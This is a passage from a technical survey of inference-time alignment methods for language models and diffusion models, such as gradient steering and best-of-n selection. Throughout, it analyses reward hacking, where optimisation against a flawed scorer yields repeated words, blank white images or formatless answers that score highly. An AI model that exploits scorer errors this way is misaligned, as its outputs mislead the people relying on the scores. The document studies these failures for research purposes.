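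## Steering text with a scorer's gradients

Token reweighting uses no gradients. The closest text counterpart of classifier guidance computes a scorer's gradients while the language model writes, which makes adversarial artifacts possible again.

### Two ways around discrete tokens

Tokens are discrete, so a gradient cannot change them slightly the way it can change pixels. But the network's internal values are continuous. The first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and the later layers compute further lists called hidden states. The last layer turns the final hidden state into logits.

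One method changes the language model's hidden states in the direction that raises the score, and the model then generates the tokens. The other optimizes embeddings or logits for the text and converts the result back to tokens.

Converting an optimized embedding back to a word can undo the gain in score. Suppose "cat" has the embedding 0 and "dog" has the embedding 1. A scorer gives "cat" a 1 and "dog" a 2, but it gives a 9 to the point 0.4, which is not a word. An optimizer moves to 0.4, rounding returns "cat", and the score drops to 1. Rounding removed the adversarial artifact, but the optimizer still missed "dog", the higher-scoring word. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a related problem in diffusion models for text, where the discrete vocabulary has no usable gradient and the geometry of the raw embedding space makes the gradient there ill-conditioned.

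Editing hidden states has a different limitation. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out that adding a vector to the last hidden state can produce only some distributions, generally not including the tilted one. A vector with a thousand entries cannot set 50,000 logits independently, and the logits of tokens with similar output weights rise and fall together. The sampler is therefore likely to be somewhat biased even with a perfect scorer.

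### How PPLM edits hidden states

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes PPLM, an early method of the first kind, and uses it to steer GPT-2 toward a topic or a sentiment. The topic scorer is a list of words, and its reward is the log of their combined probability of being the next token. The sentiment scorer is a one-layer classifier, trained on movie reviews, that takes the average of GPT-2's final hidden states as input.

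GPT-2 stores a set of internal arrays for the text so far, H, and later predictions depend on earlier tokens only through H. For each new token, PPLM does the following:

1. Start with an edit ΔH of zero, and compute log p(a | H + ΔH), where a is the wanted attribute.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient g with respect to ΔH, and add αg/‖g‖^γ to ΔH, where α is the step size.
3. Repeat these two steps 3 to 10 times.
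4. Run GPT-2 with H + ΔH and draw the next token.

The sentiment classifier also needs the next token, which has not been sampled yet. PPLM substitutes the average of all token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability. If "good" and "bad" each have a probability of 0.5, the classifier's input includes the midpoint of their embeddings.

For sentiment, γ is 1, so every step has the same length in each layer, however small the gradient is. Unlike classifier guidance for images, the steering therefore doesn't weaken as the class probability approaches 1.

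Dathathri and colleagues warn that an unchecked gradient quickly leads to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". They use the unedited model to prevent this in two ways. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 discourages edits that change the next-token distribution too much. The sampler then draws from a blend of the edited probability p̃ and the original p, proportional to p̃^c · p^(1−c), with c usually between 0.8 and 0.95. This blend is a weak filter, since a token whose probability is raised from one in a million to 0.5 by an edit still has a blended weight of 0.13 at c = 0.9.

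### What readers noticed and perplexity missed

To evaluate sentiment control, Dathathri and colleagues had annotators judge whether each text had the requested sentiment and rate its fluency from 1 to 5. A second classifier, trained on different movie reviews, also checked the sentiment, and a separate language model computed perplexity. The selection rows keep the best of ten texts according to the steering classifier, after discarding repetitive ones:

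| Method | Right sentiment, annotators | Right sentiment, second classifier | Perplexity | Fluency, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.3% | 52.2% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| Gradient | 39.6% | 64.4% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| Selection | 41.5% | 62.2% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| Both | 73.7% | 78.8% | 46.6 | 3.29 |

The gradient improved sentiment on both held-out measures, so this was not reward hacking on sentiment. But human ratings of fluency fell by 0.75 points, even though perplexity under a language model stayed the same. Selection with the same classifier improved sentiment about as much without reducing fluency, which suggests that editing the hidden states caused the drop.

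On topics, the gradient raised the share of on-topic texts from 11.1% to 46.9%, compared with 15.8% for selection, and fluency fell only from 3.60 to 3.39. Related words that were not on the scorer's list also became more common, so the edits had moved the text toward the topic and not just toward the listed words.

### Large steps and repeated words

PPLM's usual step size for topics was 0.01. Dathathri and colleagues ran a small sweep of step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.1, steering continuations of "The potato" toward science. Up to 0.04, the text remained readable, although some of the science was absurd. At 0.05, PPLM produced one ordinary sentence and then kept repeating the word "experiment". At 0.1, the repetition began in the first sentence and continued to the end.

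This gradient-steered text should score very highly but means nothing. The reward depends on the probability of the listed words, so it is close to its maximum whenever one of them is almost certain to come next. Dathathri and colleagues say they wanted a listed word to appear at least once in the passage, not at every position. The reward did not match this goal, so the failure fits the narrow definition of reward hacking. However, the scorer was a word list with an obvious flaw, and the sweep shows only one sample per step size, without scores or ratings.

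The KL penalty and the blend do little to stop such a loop because repetition is so predictable. Stopping the edits after 20 tokens worked better. At a step size of 0.03, this turned two samples that had ended in repeated words into ordinary sentences, much as switching off classifier-free guidance early preserved fluency.

### Editing toward a predicted reward

PPLM's scorers measure narrow attributes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to general alignment. Its method, RE-Control, trains a value function on the language model's hidden states and follows that function's gradient during generation.

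The value function V is a small network that predicts the final reward. Much as in controlled decoding, it is trained to match its own value one token later and, at the end, the reward model's score. During generation, RE-Control starts with an edit u of zero and repeatedly adds α∇V(s + u) to it, where s is the current hidden state and logits. This update has no KL term, so the step size α and the number of steps have to keep the edit small.

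The method edits the same numbers that V scores, so an edit can raise V without improving the text or even changing it. One could detect this by comparing V with the reward model's score for the finished response as the strength increases.

*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) reports only the reward half of that comparison, for its own version of the method. The average reward, from the same reward model that supplied V's training targets, was highest at a step size of about 0.5 and at 100 steps per token. It fell when either setting was larger. Without the values of V, we can't tell whether the edits exploited errors in V or simply over-steered.

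Pref-CTRL adds two terms to V's training. A margin term widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses, and a regularizer keeps V's scores for the model's own responses close to those for preferred ones. The table shows results for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts. The last three columns give how often each judge preferred the steered response to the one human raters had preferred:

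| Value function | Average reward | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control | −5.408 | 81.9% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| With margin term | −5.358 | 80.7% | 82.5% | 72.4% |
| With both terms | −5.288 | 82.9% | 85.6% | 74.6% |

With the margin term alone, the reward rose slightly while all three win rates fell, and Ashrafi and colleagues suggest reward hacking as the reason. The evidence for this is weak. Sampling error is a little over one percentage point for each win rate, so only the DeepSeek judge's drop stands out. With both terms, the reward was even higher, yet the win rates recovered. The experiment also compares differently trained value functions rather than different steering strengths, and it includes no unsteered responses.

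A comparison that does include them, in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), is more favorable to RE-Control. In that comparison, RE-Control raised the win rate on HH-RLHF from 66.7% to 80% and the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 62% to 74%.

### Optimizing a whole response

Yuan and colleagues' own method, SEA, optimizes the logits of an entire response at once:

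1. The base model writes a response, and SEA keeps the logits at every position.
2. SEA computes the gradient of log p(y | x) + λr(x, y) with respect to those logits, takes a step uphill and adds random noise. The scorer rates the most likely token at each position, but the gradient treats the choice as a smooth mixture of tokens.
3. After many such steps, SEA converts the logits to text, using a mask based on the base model's k most likely tokens.
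4. The base model revises the text to complete unfinished sentences and remove redundancy.

The base model can filter out strange text in three places: the log p(y | x) term, the mask and the revision. Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of removing the first. These are the results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 TruthfulQA questions:

| Version | Average reward | Truthful answers |
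|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.14 | 59% |
| SEA | −3.64 | 78% |
| SEA without the log p term | −3.87 | 71% |
| SEA without the reward | −4.02 | 70% |

In runs with four starting points, removing the log p term slightly lowered the reward. If the term had been preventing a large exploit, the reward should have risen. With one starting point, removing the term also lowered the reward but raised truthfulness from 69% to 76%, so the effect on truthfulness is unclear. The mask and the revision may have been doing most of the filtering.

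Most of the improvement did not depend on the reward gradient. Without it, SEA still achieved 85% of the reward gain and 11 of the 19 percentage points gained in truthfulness. Yuan and colleagues credit the random exploration, but the base model's revision could also explain these gains.

On 200 GSM8K problems, SEA's average reward was 7.28, compared with 1.78 for best-of-64, but SEA solved only two more problems.

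Yuan and colleagues also argue that SEA is no more prone to reward hacking than best-of-n. Three LLM judges gave SEA win rates of 90% to 93%, compared with 71% to 76% for best-of-128, at nearly the same reported KL divergence (3.91 and 3.86 nats). The KL comparison is doubtful. The best-of-n figure matches the formula for a whole response, but in an example they plot, SEA's divergence reaches about 5 nats at most of the token positions. SEA's 3.91 may therefore be an average per token, in which case SEA moved much farther from the base model than best-of-n did.

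### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Some 2026 methods edit only selected tokens. *Latent Reward Steering* (2026) converts the hidden state to a sparse vector, in which most entries are zero. When a rule triggers steering, the method follows a reward model's gradient on that vector and adds the resulting change to the hidden state.

In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang choose the positions by entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. An entropy of 1.5 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about 4.5 tokens. Their method, GGRO, uses a threshold of 1.5 or 2, depending on the task, and builds a response in segments:

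1. The base model writes until the entropy exceeds the threshold, which ends the segment.
2. The reward model scores the segment, and its gradient estimates how much each possible replacement for the first token would change the score.
3. GGRO inserts the token with the largest predicted gain, and the base model writes the rest of the segment again.
4. After up to eight versions, GGRO keeps the one with the highest reward and starts the next segment.

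The gradient accurately predicts the effects of only small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. When Lin and Zhang drew the inserted token at random from the gradient-based probabilities, it was often incoherent, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 95% to 89%. A reward model's gradient can evidently favor tokens that make no sense in context. The base model does not choose the inserted token, but it generates the text that follows, and the final selection can reject a bad version.

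GGRO did well on held-out measures. With Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rating of responses to HH-RLHF prompts rose from 8.03 without steering to 8.75, compared with 8.67 for best-of-64. Much of the benefit on reasoning tasks came from selecting segments, as the accuracy figures show:

| Method | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| Segment selection without the gradient | 93.0% | 52.9% |
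| GGRO | 95.0% | 54.0% |

The gradient added two correct answers out of 100 on ARC-Challenge and about two out of 210 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects.

Lin and Zhang also increased the number of versions per segment from one to eight on MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy kept rising, while the reward increased moderately and then leveled off, so there was no reward hacking within that range. They did not test GGRO at rewards as high as those best-of-n reached in the same experiment, so it is unknown whether GGRO would resist hacking there.

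Lin and Zhang's results for SEA were much worse than Yuan and colleagues'. With SEA, Gemini's average rating fell from 8.03 to 7.34 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 7.66 to 6.89 for a 3-billion-parameter one. SEA lowered the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 30.7%, but raised the larger model's from 44.1% to 49.9%. Lin and Zhang write that changing the logits directly often produces incoherent text, which the base model's revision cannot fully repair. They were testing a rival to their own method. They also do not report the reward of SEA's responses, so these failures could be reward hacking or over-steering.

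### The missing experiment

PPLM's output repeating the word "experiment" shows that gradient steering can produce meaningless text that gets a high score from a crude scorer. The evidence that this happens with learned reward models is much weaker, because none of these experiments pairs a high score from such a model with human ratings showing that the steered text is meaningless.

A direct test would steer one language model with one reward model's gradient, well past the strength that gives the best responses. It would measure the reward before and after conversion to tokens, the score from an unrelated reward model, and ratings from people who read the complete responses. A high reward that disappears on conversion would be an artifact that never reaches the reader. If the reward stayed high after conversion but readers found the text meaningless, that text would be the equivalent of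 an adversarial image.

Removing the KL penalty, the token mask and the revision one at a time and repeating the test would show how much each one filters out.

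## Choosing among finished samples

Best-of-n does not need the filters that gradient steering depends on, since it can select a strange text only if the base model writes one. It still exploits scoring errors, because a response can rank first either because it is good or because its score is too high.

### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Khalaf and colleagues describe best-of-n in terms of the winner's curse, which is economists' name for a problem in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder usually overpays because they guessed too high.

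Suppose response quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds independent error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then has an average score of 2.50 but an average quality of only 1.25, with scorer error making up the difference. With 1,000 responses, the average score rises to 4.58 and the average quality to 2.29. As the number of responses grows, the scorer overestimates the winner's quality by more, but the winner's average quality still rises.

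Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that selecting by score never lowers quality when quality is normally distributed and the scorer's errors are independent of it and either normal or confined to a narrow range. Selection can do harm only if the errors are worse than this, such as rare but very large errors, or errors concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs.

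As an example of the second kind, rank all outputs by proxy reward and let u be an output's percentile, from 0 to 1. True quality equals u, except in the top 5%, where it is zero. The highest percentile among n draws has the density n·u^(n−1), so the winner's expected quality is the integral of u · n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 0.95, which is

n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1).

| n | Average percentile of the winner | Chance that the winner is in the top 5% | Expected quality |
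|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

Quality peaks at four samples and falls to almost nothing by 64. Yet this scorer orders about 90% of random pairs correctly, so it would do well in a test on held-out pairs.

### How far selection moves the outputs

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at percentile u by n·u^(n−1), which is never more than n. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. Since log u averages −1/n among them,

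KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives a divergence of 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. It assumes that no two outputs tie. When ties are possible, it is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) plots examples in which the exact divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps growing.

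In the three-output example, the broken text appears in 1.6% of sets of 16 draws and 63% of sets of 1,000. The expected true reward rises from 0.549 without selection to a peak of 0.954 at about n = 38, then falls to 0.37 at n = 1,000. Exact tilting with the same scorer never exceeded 0.588. Best-of-n does better here because it uses only the order of the scores. The broken text's score of 8 has no more effect than a score of 2.1 would, whereas tilting raises that text's weight exponentially with its score. Selection therefore limits the effect of extreme scores much as a cap on the reward would, but this protection stops working once n is large enough for the broken text to appear regularly.

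### The first scaling curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to measure how this decline develops. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

The gold score R rose and then fell with both methods. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the curves:

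- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and both formulas set the base model's score to zero. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at 4 nats, or about 148 samples, the score would return to the base model's level at roughly 24 million samples. The decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

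Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger base model gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

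These smooth curves average over many prompts and describe how the scores of small GPT-3 proxies diverge from those of a larger reward model in the same family. They also hold to some extent in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

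### Whether a decline is inevitable

A theorem by Khalaf and colleagues carries the title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it claims less than that. It says that as n grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That allows four shapes:

- a steady rise
- a rise followed by a fall, which is reward hacking
- a fall followed by a rise, which they call reward grokking
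- a steady fall

The shape of the true-reward curve depends on how true reward changes with the proxy percentile at both ends of the scale. Reward hacking occurs if true reward increases with the proxy score among the lowest-scored outputs and decreases among the highest-scored. If responses improve with the proxy score across the whole scale, selection never lowers true reward.

Even the claim of a single turn is too strong, because the curve can turn twice. Suppose the scorer ranks responses correctly, except that it gives a huge bonus to a random one in every thousand. Responses with the bonus outrank all the others but keep their correct order among themselves. If quality is uniform between 0 and 1, the winner's expected quality rises from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.96 at n = 45, falls to 0.70 at n = 2,000, and climbs back to 0.90 at n = 10,000. It falls because 2,000 draws include only about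 two responses with the bonus, so the winner is just the better of two random responses. It recovers because 10,000 draws include about ten. The proof wrongly applies a result about fixed functions to one that changes with n. The theorem does hold when true reward, plotted against the proxy percentile, has a single peak.

### Tuning the strength of selection

If there is one peak, it is possible to find it and stop there. HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, needs a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which the slope of the expected true reward is zero:

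∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. In the example with the worthless top 5%, the solution is n ≈ 3.9, which rounds to 4.

The same approach can tune the guidance strength λ in soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random but favors high scores. At λ = 0 every response has an equal chance, and at very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. The right λ is the one at which true reward no longer correlates with the proxy among the picked responses. The theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues report that the search for λ is numerically harder.

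The same paper also introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random. Its divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of exact tilting's at the same expected proxy reward. This result applies to tilting by percentile, and percentiles cannot exceed 1, however extreme the raw score. Best-of-Poisson therefore would not reproduce the tilt by raw scores that made the broken text the most common output.

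Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuning λ on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They took one reward model's scores as the true reward and made a proxy by reversing the order at the top of the scale. Reversing only the top 5% made ordinary best-of-n decline. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10%.

A larger experiment used proxies with naturally occurring errors. The data came from an earlier study and contained 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote the responses, and a gold reward model scored them. Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller proxies, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs. They added 25% label noise to half of the datasets to imitate disagreement between raters. The proxies scored all the responses to 800 of the prompts.

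In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as n grew, and this pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and less training data. In others it fell from the start, so the best setting was no selection. In a few it dipped or stayed flat before rising at large n. Where reward hacking occurred, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed nearly level as n increased.

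The drawback is that someone has to supply true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a stronger reward model or an LLM judge, but the tuned setting is then only as good as the model that supplies the scores. Using a single setting for all prompts is also a compromise, since the scorer may be reliable on some prompts and badly wrong on others.

### Average reward or win rate

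Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n is a good method. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use ε for a reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's ordinary responses. Best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as it was under the base model, so it can favor the outputs where the error is largest. The average error among the selected outputs can then reach √n × ε. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.04 at n = 16 and 0.32 at n = 1,000.

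A small n limits this damage but may miss good responses. In the worst case, the best choice of n leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method leaves one proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

Huang and colleagues propose a method that reaches the better rate. Tilting multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its reward, but their method multiplies it by

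max(0, (r − m)/β),

where β sets how cautious the method is and m makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs that score below m drop out, and above m the weight grows in a straight line. In the three-output example, β = 0.206 gives m = 0. The better answer B then gets 96% of the probability and the broken text 4%, for an expected true reward of 0.961. The straight line limits how much an extreme score can gain. It doesn't make the method safe at every setting, since at β = 0.006 the broken text is the only output left.

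The sampler draws n responses to estimate m, then accepts or rejects responses according to their weights. Once n is large enough, drawing more only makes the approximation more accurate, so quality cannot fall below a guaranteed level. In best-of-n, by contrast, increasing n both adds computation and strengthens the steering.

In experiments with the language model Phi-3-Mini, Huang and colleagues used four reward models of increasing size and up to 8,192 samples. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the unsteered model on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set:

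| Reward model size (parameters) | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: Huang's method | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: Huang's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The reward model mattered far more than the method. Choosing from 8,192 responses lowered GSM8K accuracy with the smallest reward model and clearly raised it with the two largest. The comparison favors the new method, because Huang and colleagues picked its best β but fixed best-of-n at the largest n, where it does worst. Even with that advantage, many of the differences are within the margin of error.

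Block, who co-wrote the earlier paper, came to a more favorable view of best-of-n a year later. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that average reward is the wrong measure of success when the only feedback is which of two responses a rater prefers. They instead use the win rate, the chance that the selected response beats a fresh one from the base model. They judge the reward model by the share of ordinary pairs it ranks in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor.

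The two results are compatible. If a method gives a slightly better answer 99 times out of 100 and a dangerous one the other time, its win rate can be 99% however dangerous that answer is, because it is only one loss. Average reward can fall in proportion to the harm. The two measures agree for questions that are simply right or wrong, which may be why Huang and colleagues found such small differences on mathematics problems.

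In both papers, best-of-n also gets worse if n is too large. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the loss from scoring errors grows with n times the share of misordered pairs. Their remedy is to draw many responses and pick one at random from the top 1/M of them. No output can then become much more than M times as likely as before, however large n is. In the example with the worthless top 5%, picking from the top quarter gives an expected quality of 0.68 with unlimited samples, compared with 0.62 for best-of-4. Picking from the top twentieth gives zero. The method removes the danger of drawing too many samples, but a good choice of M still depends on where the scorer's errors begin.

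### Penalizing unusual responses

All of these remedies treat two responses with the same score alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of responses that look unfamiliar, since a reward model is least reliable on those. Their method has three steps:

1. Have the base model write ordinary responses to a set of training prompts.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on these responses.
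3. During selection, subtract a penalty proportional to the small network's prediction error, and keep the response with the highest remaining score.

The small network predicts well on the kind of text it was trained on and badly on anything else, so a large error suggests an unusual response. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used such errors as a bonus to encourage an agent to explore new situations. Yu and colleagues instead use the error as a penalty, an approach they call caution.

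They selected among up to 512 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the smallest of Huang and colleagues' four reward models. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, so MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, test it on unfamiliar problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K: best n | GSM8K: 512 | MATH-500: best n | MATH-500: 512 | BigBench-Hard: best n | BigBench-Hard: 512 |
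|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The fall from 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K is a clear case of reward hacking by selection alone, measured against correct answers rather than a second reward model. The penalty reduced the fall to 1.5 points and raised the peak.

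On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model's ratings worked best. The penalty alone picks the most typical response, and typicality is not a direct measure of quality. One of Yu and colleagues' examples suggests why this helps. In a problem where Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, one response halves David's amount by mistake. The response is long, works through numbered steps and leaves out the final line that the instructions require. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, while the penalty moved it down to 996th. For a different problem, the penalty moved a short, correct response in the required format from 976th to first.

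Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from favoring responses in a readable format. An accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is lower than guessing would achieve on its many multiple-choice questions, so the reward model was probably choosing responses with no answer that the grading program could read. Choosing responses that ignore the requested format is still a failure, but a narrower one than failing to recognize good reasoning.

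When Yu and colleagues had the small network predict the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 reached at most 74.9%. A more powerful predictor did slightly worse than a simple one because it also predicted well on unusual responses. All three benchmarks have checkable answers, and typical responses to them are often correct. In creative writing or difficult research, the best response may well be unusual, and the penalty would lower its score.

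### Searching over the noise in images

In images, choosing among finished samples means running the diffusion model several times with different random noise. A search can go further by selecting the noise at every denoising step. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, do this without gradients. At each step, their method works as follows:

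1. Draw random noise as a starting point.
2. Propose four alternatives. Each is fresh random noise with probability 0.4, and otherwise a small move away from the current noise.
3. Estimate the finished picture for each alternative, score the estimates, and keep the noise with the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twenty times, then take the denoising step with the noise that is left.

They compared this search with best-of-4 and with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many complete paths through a fixed set of noise choices. The base model generated 64×64-pixel ImageNet pictures. One reward was brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and another was the probability that Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier gave the intended class:

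| Method | Runs of the denoising network | Brightness | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Best-of-4 | 72 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Tree search | 3,888 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Ramesh and Mardani's search | 1,440 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Ramesh and Mardani report that when the search could take large steps, it occasionally produced completely white images under the brightness reward and single-color images under a reward for small file size. The problem seems to have been more common than that, because the average brightness in the table is 0.98 at the recommended step size. Pictures that bright must be almost entirely white, whatever they were supposed to show.

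Like Tang and colleagues, they blame this failure on noise that has drifted outside the range the denoising network was trained on, so it does not require gradients. Best-of-4 avoids the failure because each candidate starts from ordinary noise, but it increases brightness much less. As with the white duck, the score measured brightness accurately but did not take the picture's subject into account.

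The results with Stable Diffusion v1.5 were less extreme, with an average brightness of 0.71. Ramesh and Mardani found that the search kept using the same few ways to raise the reward. To reduce file size, it blurred the picture or turned a photograph into a cartoon. Under both simple rewards, it shrank or hid the subject. With CLIP score as the reward, it exaggerated an animal's distinctive features, such as the curved beak of a kākāpō, a flightless parrot. The exaggerated pictures may really match the prompt better, but Ramesh and Mardani did not check this with a held-out measure or human raters. They also did not check the class probability of 0.99 with a second classifier. By contrast, the gradient-free search by Ye and colleagues raised scores it had not optimized.

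### Selecting at every step of a solution

Search in text generation can also choose among unfinished outputs. In mathematical reasoning, a step-level scorer rates each line of a solution and the search selects one line at a time, much as controlled decoding can select blocks of tokens. Tree searches keep several partial solutions and return to whichever looks most promising.

Repeated selection is much stronger than a single choice at the end. Choosing among four finished solutions can make a given solution at most four times as likely as under the base model. Choosing among four versions of each of ten lines can make it up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely. A solution in which every line is slightly overrated would hardly ever appear among four finished samples, but a line-by-line search can assemble it. That search also requires the scorer to score unfinished reasoning, and if a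 convincing mistake is selected in the second line, all the later lines build on it.

Moderate use does help, as Lin and Zhang's segment selection showed on reasoning tasks. But they tried at most eight versions per segment, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of samples at which best-of-n declined, so their experiments are weak evidence about the effects of a long search. There is some protection when answers can be checked, because a final check can reject a solution that only looked good line by line.

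### Gradients and selection with the same reward

Comparing methods at the same n or guidance strength is uninformative, because these settings measure different things. KL divergence is not a reliable common scale either, because a model can drift far in ways unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, and that its gold score starts to fall at a similarly higher divergence.

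At equal proxy rewards, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score later peaked higher. If the damage depended only on proxy gain, a gentler method would not help anyone who wanted the same gain. But the result doesn't transfer directly to guided decoding. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to adjust the model's weights over many prompts and never follows the reward model's gradient with respect to a particular text, so it has no direct way to find a tiny change to a text that fools the scorer.

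The closest test with the scorer's own gradient is PPLM's sentiment experiment. The gradient and selection improved sentiment about equally, but only the gradient made the text less fluent. However, the scorer was a very simple classifier, and the gain was modest. A comparison at higher rewards, with a modern reward model and human readers, would show whether following the gradient leads to reward-model errors that selection does not.
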